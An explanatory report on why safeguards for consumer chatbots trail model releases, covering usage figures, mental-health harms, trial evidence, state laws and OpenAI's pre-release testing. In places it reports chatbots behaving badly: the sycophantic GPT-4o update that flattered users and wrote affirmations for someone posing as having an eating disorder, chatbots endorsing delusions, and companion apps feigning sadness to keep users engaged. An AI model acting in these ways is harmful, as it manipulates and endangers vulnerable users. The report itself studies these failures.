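# Why safeguards for consumer chatbots lag behind their capabilities, and what has been proposed

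## What are consumer chatbots, and what does it mean that their safeguards lag?

A consumer chatbot is an AI product that a company offers directly to the public and that people converse with in ordinary language, by typing or speaking. Its replies come from a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting likely words. OpenAI released the best-known example, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Its rivals include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Other products, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer companionship and conversation more than help with tasks.

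A chatbot predicts its replies instead of following a script, so nobody can check them all before release. Developers can shape the model's tendencies, test it on sample conversations, and repeat both steps when the model changes. Unscripted replies make safeguards harder to build. Safeguards are any measures meant to prevent or limit harm to users, from model training to legislation. Critics say they lag because companies replace their chatbots every few months, while tests, studies and laws take longer. The result is a governance gap, the distance between what a chatbot can do to its users and what tests, company rules and laws can detect, prevent or remedy. The harms at issue are to mental health, relationships and personal safety in a crisis.

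### Companion and general-purpose chatbots

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) defines companion chatbots as conversational agents designed for sustained social interaction, usually with a lasting persona. Companies such as Replika, Chai and Nomi make them by retraining a language model and giving it standing instructions to maintain a coherent character. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on the same technology, but their makers sell them for many tasks.

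In practice, people also use general-purpose chatbots as companions. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, gathers the survey evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute found that around a third of respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Of those, only 5% used a product marketed for companionship. In a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, 79% had used an AI companion, and the one they preferred was ChatGPT. This kind of use often develops gradually. In one six-month interview study, participants who began with practical tasks drifted into more intimate exchanges, and some became dependent. Developers also train general-purpose models to sound warm, which does little to discourage this shift.

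JCOTS goes a little far in concluding that policy has no good reason to separate companion chatbots from general-purpose ones. In a study the commission cites, researchers posed as adolescents in crisis to 25 chatbots. The general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the companion chatbots. A rule limited to companion products would therefore cover the weaker performers, but it would miss most of the emotional use, which happens on general-purpose chatbots.

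That use is large because the audience is. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, by the OpenAI figure quoted in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, and its own 2026 survey found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots. JCOTS reports these figures for the United States:

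- About half of adults use chatbots and a quarter do so almost daily, according to a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center. Some 14% of adults use them for companionship or emotional support.
- Among 13- to 17-year-olds, 64% use chatbots and 28% do so almost daily (Pew, 2025).
- About 5.4 million young people, or 13.1%, have used generative AI for mental health advice, by the estimate of researchers at RAND and Harvard.

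Figures for "AI companions" are harder to interpret. Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had used one, while only 9% told Pew that they used Character.AI. Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey counted as a companion.

### Features that raise the stakes

Some features make a chatbot matter more to a user's wellbeing than a search engine does. Memory across sessions lets it bring up last month's quarrel or diagnosis, so a new conversation feels like continuing a relationship. A persona with a stable name, manner and show of affection triggers more or less automatic social responses, even in people who know they are dealing with a machine. Voice adds tone and timing. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the voice models it added to ChatGPT in July 2026 can listen and speak at the same time, which makes taking turns and interrupting feel more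 natural.

Some chatbots start conversations themselves, so their messages reach people who had not thought of opening the app. Companion apps have done this for some time. In October 2026 OpenAI began a trial in which its "dots", agents that keep working on tasks between conversations, text their owners unprompted. For now the trial covers only adults in the United States on an expensive plan, and the texts are supposed to be updates.

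Persuasiveness is harder to trace to one feature. A chatbot fits its argument to what the user has just said, in a tone that people like. JCOTS describes a 2025 experiment in which participants found AI-written replies more compassionate than those of human experts. Advice that feels understanding is easier to accept, whether or not it is good. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of truth or the user's interests, makes this worse. It arises partly because models are trained on human ratings, and raters tend to reward agreement.

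None of these features is harmful in itself. A lonely person may need a patient listener at three in the morning, and nearly 40% of the teenage companion users in the Common Sense survey said they had carried social skills over into their human relationships. But constant availability also removes the points where a conversation would usually stop. OpenAI removed one in August 2026 when it lifted the cap on text chats for free users, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

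### Four harms

Several suicides after long exchanges with chatbots brought the subject to public attention. Four kinds of harm recur in the research, lawsuits and statutes.

A *poor response to a crisis* occurs when a user shows signs of danger and the chatbot misses them, omits a crisis referral (directing the person to a hotline, a professional or someone they trust), or helps the user plan the harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that came to more than a million people a week. The estimate does not show how often the chatbot responded poorly or whether it caused the distress.

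*Reinforcement of delusions* means that a chatbot accepts a user's false belief and elaborates on it while the user loses touch with reality. Journalists call the result "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Sycophancy contributes to the problem, and so do long conversations, during which some safeguards weaken.

*Emotional reliance* is attachment to or dependence on a chatbot that harms a person's wellbeing, relationships or obligations. Fondness alone does not count. Fraser and colleagues note that chatbots often supplement human relationships and that users generally know they are talking to a chatbot. Reliance also makes product changes painful, because an update can alter or remove the character someone is attached to.

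*Sexual or manipulative exchanges with minors* include erotic roleplay, declarations of love, and pressure on a child to keep talking or reveal private information. Some companion apps respond to a goodbye with simulated sadness, a tactic that also works on adults. Children may be easier to manipulate because their impulse control is still developing, though there is little direct evidence on children and chatbots.

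### The layers of safeguard

Protection against these harms comes in layers, from the inside of the model outwards:

1. Training teaches the model to recognize distress, avoid feeding delusions and suggest outside help.
2. Written behavior rules tell developers what to train for. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. In October 2025 the company extended the self-harm section to signs of delusion and mania, and in December it added principles for users under 18.
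3. Filters and routing work during the conversation. Separate software looks for warning signs, then blocks a reply or passes the exchange to a model that handles such cases better.
4. Product settings include hotline links, reminders to take a break, parental controls and age assurance, which is any method of establishing how old a user is. Character.AI went furthest in 2025 and ended open-ended chat for minors.
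5. Testing and disclosure check the rest. Companies run tests before release and report some of the results in a system card, and outside groups run their own.
6. Law can make any of these compulsory, and can give regulators or injured people a way to enforce them.

Apart from outside testing and law, all of this depends on the company choosing to keep doing it. OpenAI, for example, planned an "adult mode" that would let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. It postponed the launch, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after internal advisers had reportedly warned of serious risks. *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots*, an article from the American nonprofit Fathom, argues that no rule would have stopped OpenAI from changing its mind again, or a competitor from launching the same thing.

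### Model releases beside lawmaking

The lag is easiest to measure in ChatGPT because OpenAI publishes dated notes on its changes. The table lists the successive main models used in ordinary ChatGPT conversations alongside the progress of SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, and later state laws.

| Date | Main chat model in ChatGPT | Law |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
| January 30, 2025 | | Senator Steve Padilla introduces SB 243 |
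| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | |
| October 13, 2025 | | Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 243 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 | |
| January 1, 2026 | | SB 243 takes effect |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | |
| End of July 2026 | | Sixteen states have passed chatbot laws |
| August 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 (Luna for free users, Sol for subscribers) | |
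| October 7–8, 2026 | GPT-6 (Luna and Sol) | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol, in a version for everyday chat | |
| 2027 | | Further state laws begin; first annual reports due under SB 243 |

The model dates come mainly from OpenAI's release notes. 9to5Mac is the source for the launch of GPT-5 and its first successors, and NDTV is the source for GPT-5.5 Instant. Europa Press reported the latest change in *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026). OpenAI's most capable new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also came out in November, but OpenAI offers it for professional work, coding and developers, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so it does not belong in the count.

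SB 243 took eleven months from introduction to effect, and in that time OpenAI changed the main model three times. Two of the changes fell in the eleven weeks between the governor's signature and the first day of the law. For the laws that begin in 2027 the distance is greater. A legislator who introduced a bill in January 2026 would have known ChatGPT with GPT-5.2. Five changes had followed by the end of November, three of them after July, with the start of those laws still ahead. The pace has also picked up. GPT-4o held its place for almost fifteen months, and OpenAI then made eight changes in less than sixteen. (Sol has been the subscribers' model since August, so free users may have seen one fewer.)

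Even this count leaves out updates that didn't change a model's name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a new default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026, a change of tone in February, and an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March that cut back on teasers like "You'll never believe…". All of these changes can affect how long people talk to a chatbot and how they feel about it.

But a new model is not necessarily more dangerous. Ten days before SB 243 became law, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to users in distress. When GPT-5.2 came out, Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, said that it improved on "pretty much every dimension of safety", including self-harm and emotional reliance, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). She also said she was proud of how fast the company releases models. Her claim about safety may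 be true, but frequent releases leave people outside the company less time to check it.

### Evidence, testing and law

Three separate delays go under the name of lag, and they need different remedies.

The evidence lag is the time researchers need to learn whether a product harms people, whom it harms, and how. Long studies are the most informative but the first to go out of date. A six-month study of ChatGPT users that began in mid-March 2026 would have spanned GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Shorter studies avoid this problem but risk missing the effect. JCOTS cites research on chatbots built for mental health treatment in which symptoms of depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible at three months.

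The testing lag is the time between changing a product and reliably knowing how it now behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too agreeable. Users noticed the problem before OpenAI detected it in testing. Outside testers are further behind. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran its prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, and again after OpenAI introduced a special mode for teenagers on August 18. Its assessment is dated October 7, the day OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6. ChatGPT had also switched to GPT-5.6 between the two rounds, or close to that time, so some of the difference the institute measured could come from the new model rather than the teen mode.

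The law lag is the time between recognizing a harm and having a rule in force. For chatbots, it has been short by legislative standards. Fraser and colleagues date the first enforceable rules, in California, New York and Australia, to between August and November 2025, and call the response unusually rapid. American states took far longer to regulate social media, and Congress has still passed no law specifically on it.

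Counting models is also a less useful way to measure lag in law than in evidence or tests, because a statute does not expire when OpenAI retires a model. SB 243 applied to GPT-5.3 on the day of its release, just as it had to GPT-5.2. But the drafters' understanding of the product does go out of date. A definition that depends on whether a company markets its chatbot as a companion can leave out a general-purpose assistant that has since gained a memory, a natural voice and the ability to text users first.

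## How strong is the evidence of harm, and why does it arrive late?

Some good evidence suggests that regular personal conversations with a chatbot can make adults lonelier, though not every trial has found this effect. It is much less certain whether chatbots cause psychosis or suicide, because both are too rare to study in trials of the size researchers can run. Chatbots also help some people, but the benefits are mostly small or brief.

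### How many users are in distress

OpenAI has the broadest data on this because it can scan its own users' conversations. In October 2025, it published its estimate of suicidal planning or intent alongside estimates for psychosis or mania and for emotional attachment. The table converts all three from shares of weekly users to numbers of people, using the same count of 800 million users.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
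|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The main percentages are shares of users, although some later papers quote them as shares of conversations. The rows overlap because one user can show several signs, so adding them up would count some people twice. The estimated number of people in each group depends on the total number of users. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the psychosis and mania group at about 490,000 people, which implies 700 million users.

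Software that looks for rare events raises many false alarms, and OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, then testing a million people would find at most 100 who are ill and flag about 1,000 who are not. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

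Even a perfect count would only measure distress among users, many of whom may have been in distress before they opened the app. Suicidal thoughts are common. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of more than 80,000 American students in which 11% had considered suicide in the past year. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's, which covers planning or intent in a week. To learn whether ChatGPT adds to the problem, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use it.

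### What the trials found

Randomized trials provide that kind of comparison, at least for common problems such as loneliness. Researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups should start out alike.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the first large trials, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT, then using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes nine groups, each combining one way of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with one kind of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). The researchers measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

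On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because all nine groups used it, and holidays or the time of year could have had the same effect. The differences between groups were small and mixed. People assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. At average levels of use, participants with either voice did better than those using text, but that advantage faded among heavy users.

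The most worrying result was that participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how long to spend, so this result is a correlation, and a bad month could have caused the longer chats. Use was also light, averaging about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

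A much larger French trial did have a comparison group. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that people found the conversations pleasant. Users may therefore not notice this kind of harm themselves.

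This is the strongest evidence of harm so far, but it has limits. Participants knew which group they were in, and some had personal conversations they would not otherwise have sought. The researchers never saw what anyone wrote, so they cannot tell which kinds of reply did the damage. The effects could also be small. In registering the trial as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the same three researchers planned for enough people to detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ. If 100 people stood in order of loneliness, a change of 0.1 would move someone in the middle by about four places.)

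A British trial raised less concern about wellbeing and more about attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and encouraged a relationship. They assigned 2,028 adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional-topics group did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, but people were not randomly assigned between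 those two groups.

Over the month, participants found the warm versions less engaging but grew sadder about ending the conversations. They also became more interested in future AI companionship than people who had the cold versions. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would produce one more such case. This pattern is much less severe than addiction, but it appeared in ordinary adults who used the AI for a few minutes a day.

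In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and enforced the break with software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and participants socialized more in person. Mood and overall wellbeing did not change significantly. The reduction in loneliness persisted two weeks after the break among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

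Most of the participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked the AI. If chatbots make people lonelier by replacing small requests for help, a safeguard against romantic or emotional talk would miss part of the problem. But the effect was small, and 42% of those who took the longer break reported little or no change in their social interactions.

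Small trials can easily miss effects of this size. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day on either Replika or word games for 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. By the same calculation used for the French plan, a simple comparison of two groups in a trial this size can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, four times the effect of the two-week break. The trial does count against the idea that companion chatbots are unusually addictive, because four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes.

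### Evidence of benefit

The most favorable results come from asking people how they feel right after a chat. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, they found that people felt less lonely after each use. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a bot that was helpful but not empathetic had only a small effect, and a useless one had none. People also underestimated how much the companion would help, so the results don't simply reflect their expectations.

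The relief people feel after a conversation may not last. In a Canadian experiment, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a fellow student they did not know, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with 2% in each of the other two groups. Sam did ease negative mood more than journaling did, and the researchers stress that they found no sign of harm. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that the warm versions lifted people's mood after a conversation, but the lift shrank over the month and brought no lasting gain in health.

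A chatbot can do better when its makers design it to encourage contact with other people. Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to use Flourish or join a waiting list for six weeks. Flourish is a wellbeing app whose chatbot suggests activities such as complimenting someone. Students with the app gained a little in positive mood, resilience and belonging, and their loneliness fell faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Two of the six authors work for the app's company and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. Comparison with a waiting list also tends to overstate a product's benefits, because some of the gain may come from feeling looked after.

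People with few other contacts might benefit more than students. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the Canadian study, also thinks AI companions could be valuable for isolated older people. Bengio and colleagues report small to moderate improvements in symptoms of depression from chatbots built for mental health, but this is not evidence that a general-purpose chatbot works as therapy.

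### Why correlations and case reports don't settle it

Surveys often find that people who use chatbots for company are lonelier than people who don't. In a French survey by the research center CRÉDOC, 40% of those who used AI for emotional or relational purposes said they were always or often lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else. Chatbots could be making people lonely, but it could equally be that lonely people turn to chatbots for company (reverse causation), or that something else, such as a divorce, leads to both.

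Following the same people over time lets researchers see which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, and the results depended on how they measured loneliness. Greater social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure, feeling disconnected predicted greater chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling more disconnected. Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other, but Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

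*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year. People who were deeply engaged at the start tended to stay engaged, and sustained engagement went with lower wellbeing, largely because those users spent less time with other people in person. But engagement at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. It was linked to wellbeing through engagement at the follow-up. The researchers measured that later engagement at the same time as wellbeing and time with others, so unhappiness could have driven the use. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey. If those who dropped out were doing especially badly or well, the study could overstate or understate the link.

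Matching users with similar non-users is another partial remedy. Researchers at Aalto University compared the Reddit posts of Replika users with those of similar people over time and found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in the Replika users' posts, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. But users often said in interviews that they had turned to the companion during a period of grief, loneliness or a breakup, and matching on old posts can't fully account for a recent breakup.

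Case reports can include transcripts, which can show, as surveys can't, that a chatbot endorsed a delusion or discussed a method of suicide. A transcript is good evidence that a safeguard failed, but it can't show how often such cases occur or what would have happened without the chatbot. If some tragedy happens to one person in 10,000 each year regardless of technology, it will happen to about 80,000 of a chatbot's 800 million users, and some of them will have talked to the chatbot shortly before. To tell whether the tragedy is more common among users, researchers need the base rate, meaning how often it happens to comparable people who don't use chatbots.

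Trials cannot fill this gap. In the French trial, about 6,000 people used a chatbot for four weeks. For an event that rare, the most likely number of cases in such a trial is zero, even if the chatbot makes the event ten times as common. Trials also recruit adults, often students, and monitor their welfare, while the most serious reported cases involve vulnerable people, some of them minors, using the product alone for months. The absence of psychosis from the trial results is therefore not reassuring.

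Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that there was no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health issue. They thought people with existing vulnerabilities might use chatbots more and also be more likely to have their symptoms amplified. They called the evidence on companion chatbots early and mixed. The French trial and the deactivation experiment came later and strengthen the case on loneliness. Their conclusion still looks right for psychosis and suicide, but it reflects a lack of systematic studies and does not show that chatbots are safe.

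### Why studies trail the products

A good trial takes most of a year even when it goes smoothly. The French researchers had ethics approval in October 2025, ran the experiment from late January to the end of February 2026, and had a working paper out by August. That is fast for social science, partly because the trial lasted only four weeks. ChatGPT's main model during the experiment was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had replaced three times by the time Fortune covered the results in mid-August.

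Other studies took longer. The students in the Flourish trial used the app in the fall of 2024, and the paper appeared in January 2026. Zhang and colleagues began collecting data on Character.AI in September 2024, finished in May 2026 and published that September. The company ended open-ended chat for minors in late 2025, while they were still collecting data. Journal review also adds time. The paper by De Freitas and colleagues was a working paper in 2024 and a journal article in 2026. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, published in August 2026, appears to draw on the MIT and OpenAI trial, whose participants used a model that GPT-5 had replaced a year earlier.

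Shorter studies would come out sooner, but they might miss the effects of long-term use. In the deactivation experiment, people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer gained more from the break, while the amount of daily use made no difference. If that pattern is real, years of use matter more than minutes per day, and a four-week trial of new users would not detect their effect.

Limited access to data also delays the evidence. Companies hold the records of who talked to a chatbot, for how long and about what, and Bengio and colleagues name limited access to these records as an obstacle to independent research. Outside researchers often rely on what users report or share. The French participants counted their own days of use. Zhao and colleagues asked people to volunteer their ChatGPT records, and 326 of the 442 who answered the final survey did so. Fang and colleagues analyzed more than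 300,000 messages, but they had OpenAI as a partner. A company can compare millions of users before and after an update within days, but outside researchers cannot check the result without the same records.

Even full access to chat logs would not be enough to measure the gravest harms, because someone would have to link the logs to medical outcomes. Coroners and clinicians rarely record whether a person used a chatbot. Cases become known when a family finds the transcripts and speaks to a lawyer or a journalist. These cases are a poor guide to how often such harm occurs, because they leave out people whose relatives never looked at the phone and people whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help.

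Late evidence can still be useful. If people become lonelier because a chatbot replaces conversations with friends, a new model will not necessarily change that. But a chatbot's responses to suicidal users can change with any update, so old results about them go out of date quickly. Kirk and colleagues found a way to make results last longer by studying a trait, warmth, instead of a named product. On their scale, where 1 is the warmest version and −1 the coldest, attachment peaked at about 0.5. They then scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was at 0.28 and that scores were rising. Anyone who scores a new model the same way can estimate on the day of its release how close it is to that peak, without waiting for another month-long trial.

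## How do companies test for wellbeing risks before release?

OpenAI and Anthropic both test how a new model responds to suicidal users before releasing it, and both now score whole conversations as well as single replies. But OpenAI did not write its standard tests for delusions and emotional reliance until 2025, when ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. Both companies also have clearer rules for models that might help someone build a weapon than for models that might harm a person in distress.

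### The steps of a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew a faulty update, gives the fullest public account of the process. Work on a new version starts with post-training, in which developers shape the behavior of an existing language model. They train it on examples of good responses, then have it write its own and score them using reward signals such as correctness, safety and user approval. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the weight of each signal helps determine the chatbot's personality.

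As OpenAI described it in 2025, the finished candidate then goes through five steps:

1. In offline evaluations, staff run the model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it. Some sets measure skills such as math and coding, and others measure safety.
2. In expert trials, experienced staff talk to the model at length to get a feel for it. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks". For its most capable models it adds red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behavior.
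3. In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new model while everyone else keeps the old one. OpenAI compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and how they use the product.
4. At launch, the company weighs these results and decides. For big releases it publishes a system card.
5. In monitoring, staff watch usage and feedback. If something is wrong, they can rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) or bring back the old model.

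In early 2025, the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users rather than people in distress, who may never ask for anything forbidden. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it used its tests for other misbehavior, such as deception, more to track progress than to stop a release. A/B tests show whether people like a model, which matters commercially but is a poor guide to whether the model is good for them.

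### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

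The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding the model for their approval probably made it more sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces the company's first explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

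The sycophancy got through every step before launch. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its pre-launch checks.

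OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' unease. It relied on the numbers, which it later called "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, since the process didn't specify how much weight to give a tester's hunch. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the model, and people can like a model because it is sycophantic.

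Staff caught the problem quickly through monitoring. By Sunday, they could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But this fault was unusually easy to notice, because anyone could encounter the flattery in an ordinary chat. If an update had made ChatGPT mishandle one suicidal conversation in a thousand, few users would have seen it, and those who did would have struggled to complain. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, so outsiders had no particular reason to examine it.

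OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Most importantly, it said it would treat problems of behavior and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgment. It also admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and said it had seen less of this use a year earlier.

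### The tests OpenAI added in October 2025

OpenAI added some of the missing tests with the October 3 update to GPT-5, about two months after the model's launch. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated October 27, introduced two sets of test conversations. One covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other, which OpenAI labels "mental health", covers users who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania.

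A second language model, rather than a person, scores these tests by checking whether each response breaks OpenAI's policy on the subject. The metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of responses that do not break the policy, so 0.9 means that nine in ten passed. The table also shows two other measures that OpenAI published the same day: its estimate of how much undesirable responses fell in actual use, and ratings by clinicians.

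| Subject | Score, August 15 version | Score, October 3 version | Fall in undesirable responses in actual use | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 0.273 | 0.926 | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | about 80% | 42% |
| Self-harm: signs of intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 65% (all self-harm) | 52% (all self-harm) |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | as above | as above |

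According to a footnote, the first two tests did not exist when the August version launched. OpenAI ran them on that version afterwards. For seven weeks, the default model in ChatGPT would have failed almost three-quarters of the test on delusions and psychosis, and OpenAI had no standard test that could have revealed this before launch.

The low scores overstate how often the models failed in ordinary use. OpenAI deliberately built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent typical conversations. Choosing cases this way also exaggerates the new model's improvement, just as a student retested only on questions they got wrong last time will probably score higher even if they have learned little. On the delusions test, failures fell by about 90%, compared with 65% in OpenAI's estimate for challenging conversations in actual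 use. The clinicians' ratings show a still smaller improvement, though they compare the new version with GPT-4o, not the August model. All three measures show improvement, so the update very likely made ChatGPT safer, but by less than the largest figures suggest.

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses as desirable or undesirable, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so clinicians have some consensus on what makes a good response, but they still disagree in about a quarter of cases. An automated grader cannot settle these disagreements because it applies OpenAI's definition of a desirable response. A score of 0.926 therefore measures compliance with company policy more directly than it measures good care.

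In *GPT 5.5*, part of a series of detailed system card reviews, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that such tests measure only whether the model broke the rules, when what matters is whether the response helped or harmed the user. A chatbot could pass by giving a suicidal person a hotline number and declining to say more, even if that person felt dismissed. This is a fair criticism of the metric, although the clinicians' ratings get closer to what he wants. To find out whether responses help, OpenAI would have to follow up with the people who received them, which is much harder before a release.

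The size of the test sets also limits what they can show. Each of OpenAI's new sets has more than 1,000 conversations, which is large for this kind of test. But even if a model passed all of 1,000 conversations that were typical of real ones, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Among the 1.2 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that rate would mean up to 3,600 failures a week, assuming one conversation each.

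OpenAI added its new tests for emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the baseline checks for future models. Mowshowitz's review shows that it was still reporting results on both with GPT-5.5.

### Why long conversations are harder to test

Most early safety tests consisted of one prompt and one reply. Anthropic built its suicide and self-harm tests this way. The prompts fell into three groups: clear danger, such as a user in crisis asking about methods; harmless requests, such as questions about prevention research; and ambiguous cases, such as fiction. The harmless requests were included to check whether a model refuses too often. In late 2025, the company's three newest models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of the dangerous prompts.

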